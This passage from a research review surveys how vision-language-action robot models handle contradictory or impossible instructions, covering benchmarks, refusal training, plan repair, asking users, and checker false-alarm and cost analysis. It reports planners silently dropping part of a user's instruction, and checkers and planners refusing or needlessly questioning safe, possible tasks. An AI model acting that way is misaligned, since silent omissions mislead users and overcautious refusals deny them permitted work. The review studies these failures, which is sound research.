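- **Spatial-relation conflicts** presuppose a false arrangement, for example that a bowl is left of a plate when it is on the right.
- **Physical-feasibility conflicts** ask for something the objects don't allow.

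Some cases involve a single step and others several, and the instruction can contain one fault or more.

Eight VLAs attempted every task from five starting arrangements. Hou and colleagues paired each run with another in which the same model started from the same arrangement but received the original, valid instruction. Without this pairing, a model that was bad at the task could seem to be refusing it.

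The table shows how often the robot achieved the original task's goal under the standard prompt. When the instruction is invalid, a lower figure is better.

| Conflict family | Average of eight models, valid | Average of eight models, invalid | π0.5, valid | π0.5, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-internal | 90.5% | 69.9% | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Object-grounding | 89.8% | 64.3% | 96.5% | 76.8% |
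| Spatial-relation | 89.7% | 51.0% | 89.9% | 79.4% |
| Physical-feasibility | 91.6% | 46.6% | 96.2% | 59.0% |

Self-contradictory instructions had the least effect. π0.5 completed the original task almost as often with a contradiction in the instruction as without one. These instructions come closest to contradictions between object properties because some of them describe incompatible states, but Hou and colleagues don't report those cases separately.

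Completing the original task isn't always harmful. If a user tells the robot to put a bowl on a plate and also to keep it off the plate, putting it on the plate satisfies half of the request. This resembles the "conflict workaround" that Yeke and colleagues found in planners. But the robot doesn't signal that it dropped the other half, which might have been the safety condition.

### Failing without stopping

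OpenVLA seemed to respond best to invalid premises, but its results don't show how often it refused. Across all four families, its success rate fell from 78.7% with valid instructions to 22.5% with invalid ones. A robot can fail at an impossible task either by stopping or by trying and missing. If a user asks for a pan that isn't there, and the robot reaches for a pot of boiling water and knocks it over, the result counts as a failure even though the robot didn't refuse.

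Hou and colleagues call this *failed persistence*. To detect it, they compared the movements in each pair of runs:

- **Target approach** is how much closer the gripper got to the original object, as a share of how much closer it got in the valid run. If it moved 30 cm closer in the valid run and 24 cm closer in the conflict run, the score is 0.8.
- **Trajectory similarity** compares the gripper's two paths, allowing for differences in timing. Identical paths score 1, and paths with an average gap of 10 cm score 0.37.
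- **Action suppression** is how much smaller the movements became. A score of 0 means no reduction, and 1 means that the arm stopped.

They then looked only at pairs in which the valid run succeeded and the conflict run failed. The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 for target approach and from 0.13 to 0.37 for action suppression. Over the first 20 actions, trajectory similarity averaged between 0.65 and 0.85. π0-FAST, for example, failed in half of the conflict runs whose valid partners succeeded. In those failures, it still made 74% of the usual approach to the original object, and its movements were only 18% smaller than usual.

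The similarity of the early trajectories is the weakest part of this evidence, because both runs start from the same position. If the gripper moves steadily for 10 cm during the first 20 actions of the valid run, an arm that never moves in the conflict run would still score about 0.6 for similarity. The other two measures are more informative, since a motionless arm would score 0 for approach and 1 for suppression. Target approach can also be misleading when objects are close together, because reaching for one brings the gripper nearer to the others.

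Together, the scores show that these models usually kept moving towards something after an invalid instruction. But results varied widely between runs, and Hou and colleagues don't classify individual failures, so the share of real stops is unknown.

### Why asking a VLA to check doesn't work

Telling the models to check the premises, and not to act if they found a conflict, did not consistently improve their behavior. Only four of the eight models approached the original target less, and four made smaller movements, but none improved on all the movement measures.

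The extra prompt made two models much worse at valid tasks. OpenVLA's success rate on these tasks fell by 20.2 percentage points and π0-FAST's by 38.8, while their completion of invalid tasks fell less, by 5.4 and 20.8 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted the models generally rather than made them more selective. By contrast, planners in RoboAbstention abstained far more often when the prompt explained when to abstain.

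The difference probably comes from training. A VLM learns from text that includes refusals and questions, whereas VLA training data usually pairs every instruction with a demonstrated movement. Some developers also delete the moments when the robot holds still. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this leaves the model with no example of not acting.

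Researchers tested six trained models in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen scene with ten possible tasks. When the instruction was empty, all six started moving in every run, and five completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of them. Two versions of the VLA GR00T N1.7 also completed some task in 61% to 73% of runs when the instruction described an impossible action. For these two versions, the instruction determined which task the robot did, but not whether it started.

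### Following the image instead of the words

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, tested false object properties more directly. Their benchmark, ICBench, changes a few words in 30 LIBERO instructions. For example, "pick up the black bowl" becomes "pick up the white bowl" when there is no white bowl, or the robot is told to put something under a cabinet when that is impossible. Three VLAs each attempted every version of a task 50 times.

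The models completed the original tasks in 76% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and the type of change. In one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 97.4% of the time with a correct description of the object and 96.2% with a false one. The word "white" made almost no difference to the robot's behaviour. Picking up the only bowl on the table may be a sensible response to a wrong colour, but there is no obvious reason why "ceramic" would make more difference.

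VLAs can also ignore a feasible instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, that assigns 50 new tasks to scenes the models know from training. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of runs and the task from training in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, completed the new task in 0.4% of runs and the task from training in 78.6%. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 69.1% of LIBERO's standard tasks and π0.5 on 51.7%.

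These results make sense if each training scene usually comes with the same task, because the model can then learn what to do from the image alone. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of runs across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. In 15 of the LIBERO-CF tasks, removing the old target from the scene doubled the average success rate on the new instruction, from 20% to 40%.

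The words have more influence when training makes them necessary. Jang and colleagues cite a test in which OpenVLA-OFT switched to a newly named task in 97% of runs in LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share the same scene. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports much worse results in LIBERO-Object, where each training task has its own set of objects. The robot completed the newly named task in 28% of runs, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

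This weakens any check of the request alone. Suppose a checker rejects the steel bowl and the user says, "All right, use the ceramic one." The new instruction is safe, so the checker approves it. But if the VLA learned to pick up the steel bowl in this kitchen, it may do so again. Reading the model's internal activations may not reveal the problem either. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that information about a newly named target was often present in the model even when the robot went for the old one.

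### Strengthening the instruction

Both benchmarks come with a method for giving the instruction's words more influence. Zhang and colleagues' method, IGAR, adjusts a model's attention, the weighting that determines how much each token affects the output. A few tokens receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. IGAR moves part of that share to other words in the instruction, without retraining the model.

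In LIBERO-Goal, this reduced the rate at which π0 completed tasks with a falsely described object from 90.2% to 46.4%. π0.5's rate fell only from 93.8% to 90.2%, and its rate on tasks with impossible locations rose slightly. On valid tasks, average success changed by at most 1.5 percentage points for any of the three models, although π0.5 lost 4 points in one group.

IGAR makes the robot less likely to complete a contradictory task, but doesn't make it refuse. In tests with IGAR, a real arm hovered or closed its gripper on nothing. Zhang and colleagues count these as safe outcomes, which is reasonable when the arm is handling a toy cube but less so when it is near a pan of hot oil.

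Fang and colleagues' method calculates one movement from the image and the instruction, and another from the image alone. It then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_image + ω(a_both − a_image)

Suppose the robot would move its gripper 10 cm left, towards a familiar cup, if it had only the image, but 4 cm left if it also had the instruction. The instruction shifts the movement 6 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the method increases that shift to 9 cm, so the gripper moves only 1 cm left.

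For π0.5, the better version of this method raised success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut completion of the old ones from 60.9% to 36.2%. Calculating each series of movements took 133 milliseconds instead of 80, and the second model nearly doubled the memory required. In real-world trials, average success rose by 17.2 percentage points.

Jang and colleagues use a similar comparison as a check before the robot moves. If the instruction would produce nearly the same first movements as an empty one, the robot holds still. This stopped five of the six models when the instruction specified no task. But an impossible or dangerous instruction can still change the movements and pass the check. "Microwave the leftovers in the steel bowl" would probably pass, because it sends the arm towards the bowl.

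### Training a VLA to refuse

Instead of adjusting the movements, developers can train the model to answer before it acts. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, did this with a system called Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA). It starts from LLARVA, a VLA that outputs text as well as movements, and trains it on 800 simulated episodes for each task. The training data contains two kinds of false premise:

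- About 65% of episodes include a plausible mistake at a tenth of their steps, such as "close the blue safe" when there is only a jar. The model learns to reply that it can't see a safe and to ask whether the user means the jar.
- About 20% include an absurd request, such as opening an elephant. The model learns to explain that there is no elephant and stop.

The test covered nine tasks, with 25 episodes each. IVA detected all the plausible mistakes, while LLARVA detected none. Hsieh and colleagues report that IVA also detected 97.78% of the absurd requests, but their results for those requests average 95.6% across the nine tasks. The 97.78% figure is the average for both kinds of false premise together.

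IVA completed 42.67% of the valid tasks, compared with 38.67% for LLARVA. This is a rise well within the margin of error, although Hsieh and colleagues describe it as a slight drop. IVA did worse than LLARVA on three tasks, including opening a drawer, where success fell from 40% to 32%. The study doesn't report how often IVA wrongly questioned a valid instruction, which would lower its success rate just as clumsy movements would.

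IVA answers in words before the robot moves, so a person or another program can read the answer first. However, IVA was tested only in simulation, on the same nine tasks used in training. The false premises were mainly about missing objects, so the results don't show whether IVA would notice that a bowl is steel when a microwave requires another material.

### Rejecting six kinds of defective instruction

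Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RationalVLA*, trained rejection on a wider range of faults. Their benchmark, RAMA, has 14,412 defective instructions for a simulated desk, of which they kept 159 for testing. The six kinds are:

- **visual**, such as a colour that no object in the scene has;
- **physical**, such as a shape or size that no object has;
- **semantic**, where the object itself is missing;
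- **motion**, where the arm can't make the movement;
- **safety**, where the request could harm people, the surroundings or the robot;
- **out-of-context**, where the request is irrelevant or nonsensical.

Software created the first four kinds by replacing words in valid instructions, for example changing "go push the blue block" to "go push the orange block". GPT-4o wrote the other two kinds. About half of the instructions in the dataset combine several faults.

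RationalVLA pairs a VLM with a lower-level movement model. The VLM processes the instruction and the scene, then produces a short reply with a special marker for either "act" or "reject". If the marker is "act", its internal representation goes to the movement model as a goal. If it is "reject", the movement model receives all zeros and the arm stays still. The representation can carry details of the instruction that a text subtask such as "bowl" would leave out, but a separate checker can't read it.

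Each test started with a defective instruction, followed by five valid ones in unfamiliar wording. Song and colleagues scored how well the robot did on the valid instructions, not its response to the defective one, since a robot that has put the wrong block in a cabinet may be unable to do the next task. For comparison, they also ran the five valid tasks without the defective instruction.

| System | First valid task, no defective instruction | First valid task, after a defective instruction | All five tasks, after a defective instruction |
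|---|---|---|---|
| Movement model alone | 65.2% | 43.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o as gatekeeper, plus movement model | 65.2% | 64.3% | 6.2% |
| RationalVLA | 80.9% | 74.3% | 20.7% |

RationalVLA did best overall, but mainly because it understood the unfamiliar wording better. The defective instruction reduced its success on the first valid task by 6.6 points, compared with 0.9 points for the system with GPT-4o as gatekeeper. This comparison may favor GPT-4o, because its score without the defective instruction appears to assume that it never rejected a valid instruction. Even so, a separate model that checks the instruction and image seems to protect the robot about as well as built-in rejection.

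Trials on a real arm have the same complication. RationalVLA completed 80% of tasks that began with a defective instruction, compared with 8.3% for the GPT-4o system. But the GPT-4o system completed only 16.7% of simpler tasks with no defective instruction, because its movement model handled phrases like "Elevate the Citrullus lanatus specimen" (lift the watermelon) poorly.

Learning to reject didn't reduce performance on valid tasks. With familiar wording, RationalVLA completed all five tasks in 48.0% of tests, compared with 41.2% for the movement model alone. This comparison can't isolate the effect of rejection training because RationalVLA also has a much larger language component.

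### How far does the training generalise?

Jang and colleagues' results suggest that a VLA may learn to refuse only the kinds of input it was trained to refuse. They trained GR00T on demonstrations in which they replaced 15% of the instructions with empty, vague or random text and made holding still the correct response. The models never completed a task when the instruction specified none, and their success on valid tasks stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%, compared with 92.5% for a model trained without the replacements. But only one of three training runs produced a model that reliably kept the arm in place, and even after this training the robot still started on impossible instructions, which looked like normal sentences.

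Instructions that exclude something pose a related problem. After learning about the danger, a user might say "use any bowl except the steel one". Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, found that π0.5 followed only 2.6% of instructions with such exclusions, although it completed 92.8% of ordinary ones. They added small trainable layers that move the model's internal representation of an exclusion, such as "any food except the chips", closer to that of an allowed request, such as "the hamburger". Success on instructions with exclusions rose to 88.5%, and success on ordinary ones barely changed, at 92.5%.

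In five household tasks on a real robot arm, the success rate with exclusions rose from 12.4% to 88.8%. The method adapts the model to a set of exclusions chosen in advance, so it might not work as well with new ones.

Li and colleagues also tried using a VLM to rewrite each exclusion as a positive command before passing it to π0.5. This reached only 55.7% success, and success on ordinary instructions fell to 71.6%. The VLM had only 2 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better. Rewriting is also harder than gatekeeping, because a rewriter must choose the right object as well as spot the wrong one.

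### Looking at the predicted future

*World action models* offer a checker something more to inspect. They predict what the camera will show as well as how the robot should move. Ruan and colleagues tested whether these predictions come true. After the robot moved, they compared the predicted image with the real one, using the model's compressed representation of each:

c = exp(−α × d)

Here d is the distance between the two representations and α is a scaling constant. A perfect prediction gives a consistency score c of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as d grows.

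Ruan and colleagues used two models, Cosmos-Policy on simulated kitchen tasks and LingBot-VA on two-arm tasks. Successful runs generally had higher consistency than failed ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed run, the chance that the successful run has the higher consistency is about 77% for Cosmos-Policy and 88% for LingBot-VA, compared with 50% for guessing. But they calculated these figures only for tasks in which successful runs had the higher average, so the figures overstate how well the score works in general.

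On other tasks, such as turning on a tap, the failures could score higher because the arm stalled and the model correctly predicted a nearly motionless scene. Ruan and colleagues call this "background collapse", and it can make a robot that has stopped making progress look very reliable.

This score also comes too late to prevent an accident, because it requires the real image from after the movement. To choose a movement before the robot acts, Ruan and colleagues had the model propose eight, each with a predicted image. They averaged the eight predictions and chose the movement whose prediction was closest to the average. The idea is that individual errors tend to cancel out, so the average is probably closer to what will happen.

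| Method of choosing | Cosmos-Policy | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|
| Single proposal | 66.6% | 90.2% |
| Closest to the average prediction | 67.3% | 93.0% |
| Try all eight in the simulator, keep the most consistent | 68.0% | Not tested |

Cosmos-Policy's gain is about eight more successes in 1,200 trials, which could easily be chance. LingBot-VA's gain is larger but comes from only ten trials per task. Even trying every movement and then resetting the scene, which is possible only in a simulator, added little.

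This method can't currently serve as a check before the robot moves, because it ranks the proposals and always carries one out, even if all eight are bad. Requiring a minimum level of agreement would fix that, but if the model treats the steel bowl like any other bowl, all eight predictions may show it going safely into the microwave. The predictions are also images of the near future, so they wouldn't show that the bowl will be too hot to hold several steps later.

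The predicted images might be more useful to a separate checker. Eze and Crick's system used a second model to evaluate predicted scenes of coloured blocks. A similar model could detect that the gripper is about to close on the steel bowl when the user asked for the ceramic one. Checking the instruction alone would not reveal this error. The image check would work only if the predicted image matched what the arm actually did.

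## What should the robot do when it finds a contradiction?

The robot can repair the plan, ask the user, inspect the object or refuse. The right choice depends on what could resolve the contradiction. The robot can add a step to deal with a hot bowl, but only the user can say whether the leftovers have to stay in a steel bowl.

| Response | When it fits | With the leftovers |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The conflict is over a changeable property | The bowl is hot after heating, so the robot hands it over on a tray |
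| Ask | It is unclear what the user wants | "May I heat the food in a ceramic dish instead?" |
| Inspect | A property is hidden, but the robot can measure it | The user says only "the bowl", so the robot tests whether it is metal |
| Refuse | The hazard is severe and no repair is acceptable | The user insists on microwaving the steel bowl |

The plan for the leftovers needs more than one response. The robot should ask about the dish first, because the answer affects the later steps. If the user agrees to a ceramic dish, the robot still needs the tray, because ceramic gets hot too.

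The robot can add the tray without asking, since the father gets his food either way. But it should ask before swapping the dish, because the user may have wanted that particular bowl. If it swapped the dish silently, it would be dropping part of the instruction, as some planners did in RoboAbstention.

### Repairing the plan

The Persian benchmark by Pourasghari and colleagues includes a simple conflict over a property the robot can change. The instruction is to pour jam into a red bowl and yogurt into a green one, but the photograph shows the red bowl upside down. The reference plan starts by turning the bowl over, a repair that doesn't require consulting the user. Gemma-3-27B's plan left out this step and poured the jam onto the upside-down bowl, while two stronger models, Gemma-4-31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, included it.

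Other repairs depend on what the user prefers, so it can help to show the user the plan. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that does this for a two-armed robot. A language model turns the user's request into a list of actions, and the user watches a simulation of them. The user can then reword the request, reorder the actions or change details such as where a cup should go, and run the simulation again before the real robot moves.

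In one study, 35 people each tried this system and two reduced versions, one with a plan they could see but not edit and one with no visible plan. People felt more in control with the full system than with no visible plan, and found the robot's behaviour easier to understand. Seeing the plan without being able to edit it didn't significantly improve either measure. Editing also took effort, with an average score of 37.9 on a workload questionnaire, compared with 29.9 for the view-only version. Task success rates didn't differ significantly.

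None of the tasks contained a planted contradiction, so the study doesn't show whether people would find one. The plans listed which arm to use, which object to move and where to put it, but not whether the object was hot or what it was made of. Someone reviewing the leftovers plan in this format would have to remember that the bowl had just been in the microwave. Displaying the assumption "cool enough to hold" beside the last step would probably help.

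### Asking the person

Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, built a robot that works out which assumptions its task depends on and asks the user to confirm them. It works as follows:

1. Software translates the instruction into temporal logic.
2. It searches for a way to control the robot that succeeds whatever the surroundings do.
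3. If there isn't one, it adds what the robot can currently see and searches again.
4. If that also fails, it works out which events could defeat the robot and finds an assumption that would rule them out.
5. It turns the assumption into a yes-or-no question, such as "Will the blue block remain within reach?"
6. If the user says yes, it adds the assumption and repeats the search. If the user rejects every assumption, the robot doesn't start.

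The robot looks before it asks the user, so it doesn't ask about things it can see with its camera. It sometimes asks for help too. For example, if a blue cube is on top of the red cube that the robot needs, the robot asks whether the user will remove the blue cube.

These questions can supply a missing assumption but can't resolve a strict contradiction. Boteanu and colleagues give the example of a robot that must pick up a red block and must also never pick anything up. No answer about the surroundings would make that request or the steel bowl request possible, so in both cases the user has to change the request.

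The software adds every confirmed assumption as though it were true. That is reasonable when the user promises to move a cube, because the user can keep that promise. It is riskier when the user answers a question such as "Is the kettle empty?", because the answer may be wrong. A checker should record that the information came from the user, so that a later measurement can override it.

Boteanu and colleagues tested the translation on 60 instructions for sorting and stacking cubes. The model translated 42 completely correctly, even though it had trained on the same 60. The researchers demonstrated the questions on a real robot but didn't study how people responded.

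### When the answer is "don't know"

A robot also needs a rule for unanswered questions. In the Persian benchmark, a language model could generate up to three rounds of questions before another model wrote the plan. A third model simulated the user, answering from a prepared set and returning "don't know" for any other question.

Pourasghari and colleagues examined the 12 lowest-scoring plans from their best system. In five, the questioning stalled on "don't know" and the planner went ahead anyway. In one of these, the robot asked which of two keyboards the user meant, got no answer and chose one arbitrarily. In three other plans, the planner missed a physical obstacle, such as a bag too small for a laptop. In two, it refused a task that was possible, once because the questions had run out before it knew which object to use.

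These were the worst plans, so the counts don't show how common each failure is. The simulated user also contributed to the failures, since a real person would know which keyboard they wanted, though they may not know whether an old bowl is enamelled steel. If the question is about what the user wants and a wrong guess is harmless, the robot can choose either keyboard and say which one it chose. If the question is about a hidden property that could make the plan dangerous, the robot should measure the property or use a different object.

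### Inspecting before committing

In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared two strategies for how much of a plan to commit to before checking the facts. A conservative agent plans only as far as its observations allow, then looks again. An aggressive agent guesses the missing facts and plans all the way to the goal, replanning when an action fails.

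They tested both strategies with three language models in two text-based simulations. In one, the agent searched nine rooms for a coin, and in the other it moved household objects between rooms. The two strategies solved a similar share of the problems. Conservative agents usually had far fewer failed attempts, except in the household simulation when the language model wrote PDDL for a classical planner.

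In the coin search, aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model when they had accurate statistics about the layout, such as that one room was west of another 83% of the time. Without the statistics, guessing saved few calls and caused many more failures. The models also treated the statistics almost as facts. A kitchen robot might similarly learn that most bowls are ceramic and then plan as though all of them were ceramic.

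Huang and colleagues recommend the conservative strategy when failures are costly or irreversible. The case for it is probably stronger in a kitchen than in their simulations, where a failed action returned an error message and changed nothing else. They also tried a hybrid that starts by guessing and becomes conservative after a set number of failures. It was a reasonable compromise in several tests, but a robot that wrongly guessed a steel bowl was microwave-safe could ruin the microwave before it stopped guessing. It would be better for the robot to decide whether to guess based on its next step. It can guess which cupboard holds the plates, but it should identify the bowl's material before starting the microwave.

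The robot also needs to check changeable properties at the right moment. *LEASH* (2026) describes a safety system that pauses the robot just before certain operations, including pouring and opening the gripper, and checks again. An action that was safe when the robot started it may be unsafe by the time it lets go. For the leftovers, the robot should measure the bowl's temperature just before the handover. It can check the bowl's material much earlier, because the material won't change.

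### Refusing, and users who insist

A refusal should cover as little of the request as possible. The robot can refuse to run the microwave with the steel bowl inside and still offer to heat the food in a pan. SafeGate rejects a command if it involves a severe hazard that the robot can't prevent, but Obi and colleagues leave repairing such commands to future work.

Asking about a dangerous request is also risky, because the user may say yes. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tested a checker that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse. When the checker asked about an unsafe instruction, a scripted user replied, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead," and the checker had to decide again.

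The checker executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the six model set-ups. But it refused immediately in 849 of the 852 trials and asked the user about only three, so the test provides little evidence about how well it resists pressure. A cheaper version of the checker did execute one unsafe instruction after the scripted reply. A user's confirmation can clarify what they want, but the safety rule should still apply because metal in a microwave is dangerous even when the user intends it.

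### How many alarms would be real?

Contradictory commands are probably much rarer than sound ones, and this makes false alarms a problem even for a good checker. Suppose that 2% of commands contain a contradiction and that a checker catches all of them. Suppose it also stops sound commands at the rate at which SafeGate blocked safe ones, 6 out of 83, or about 7.2%. In 10,000 commands:

- 200 contain a contradiction, and the checker stops all 200.
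- 9,800 are sound, and the checker stops about 708 of them.

The checker raises 908 alarms, of which only 22% are real. A household that gives 20 commands a day would get about ten false alarms a week and three real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the checker could stop at most about 2% of sound commands.

Some false alarms are also more annoying than others. SafeGate deferred about four of the six safe commands it blocked and rejected two. At those rates, the 708 false alarms would be about 472 needless questions and 236 wrongful refusals.

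The assumption that the checker catches everything is also hard to verify. As with SafeGate's 100 unsafe commands, a perfect score on 100 contradictions doesn't rule out a true miss rate of about 3%, because a checker with that rate would still catch all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After n cases without a miss, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, so it would take about 3,000 such cases to show that a checker misses fewer than one contradiction in 1,000. The household in the example would give about 146 contradictory commands a year, and a 3% miss rate would let four or five of them through.

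These figures are illustrations, not estimates for SafeGate. Its test covered unsafe commands rather than contradictory ones, and nobody seems to have measured how often commands to household robots contain contradictions.

### How severity should move the threshold

A robot should need more certainty before starting a microwave than before putting a book on a shelf. Derner turns this idea into a calculation by assigning a penalty to each mistake. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2 because the user might insist.

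Let p be the probability that an instruction is clear, and suppose the only other possibility is that it is unsafe. The expected costs are:

- **execute:** 20(1 − p)
- **ask:** p + 2(1 − p)
- **refuse:** 4p

The robot executes the plan, asks, or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected loss. Executing has a lower expected loss than asking when p, the probability that the plan is safe, is above 18/19, or about 95%. Refusing has a lower expected loss than asking when p is below 2/5, or 40%. Between these limits, the robot asks. Changing the loss assigned to an unsafe execution moves only the upper limit.

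| Cost of an unsafe execution | Refuse if p is below | Execute if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 75% |
| 20 | 40% | 95% |
| 100 | 40% | 99% |

The robot should ask more often when a mistake would be more severe, rather than refuse more often. If it is 90% sure, it should go ahead when a mistake has a severity of 5, but ask when the severity is 20. If it can easily measure the property it is unsure about, it can do that instead of asking.

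A checker with many false alarms can still be worth having if mistakes are costly enough. Using the same costs, the 472 needless questions and 236 wrongful refusals in the example with 10,000 commands cost about 1,417. Asking about all 200 real contradictions would add at most 400, bringing the total to at most about 1,817. Without the checker, the robot would execute those 200 commands, which would cost 4,000 if each mistake cost 20. The checker is therefore worthwhile even though 78% of its alarms are false. If each mistake cost only 5, executing the commands would cost 1,000, and the household would be better off without the checker. Derner chose the costs to express a preference, so a real household might reach a different answer.

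In tests on written household instructions, Derner's checker asked questions about 29% of the instructions, although only about 20% were ambiguous. It executed 72% of the clear ones, compared with 92% when the same models simply chose between executing, asking and refusing. That simpler method executed only one unsafe instruction in 852 decisions, so the checker's extra caution prevented almost no unsafe actions in these tests. The checker's total penalty for errors was lower almost entirely because it avoided other kinds of error.

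### Will people switch it off?

If a robot asks too often, its owner may turn off the checker. There doesn't seem to be a published study of how many questions people will tolerate from a household robot. Derner cites a user study by Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) in which people preferred a robot that tries something to one that refuses. That result is a reason to offer an alternative with every refusal, but it isn't evidence of how people react to frequent questions.

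The closest evidence on asking users questions comes from chat assistants and points to a different danger, that people may check answers less carefully after being asked questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before answering. These people were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the answers, compared with 81 in the other group. They also accepted 52% of the answers that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39% in the other group.

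People who had answered questions accepted a faulty answer more often when the fault was in a part that a question had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). If a robot's questions have the same effect, a user who has just agreed to a ceramic dish may be less likely to notice that the robot plans to hand it over hot. The robot therefore can't rely on the user to check the revised plan.

Developers can at least measure needless questions. Derner suggests tracking how often users confirm an instruction unchanged, since a rise would indicate that the checker has become too cautious. The change can be abrupt. When Derner based the checker's confidence only on a vote among ten answers from the same model, two of the six set-ups never executed a clear instruction without asking first.

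A robot can also avoid asking the same question twice. Once it knows that the blue bowl is enamelled steel, it can store that fact permanently, as long as it can recognise the bowl. It can't do the same with "the kettle is empty", because someone may fill the kettle later.
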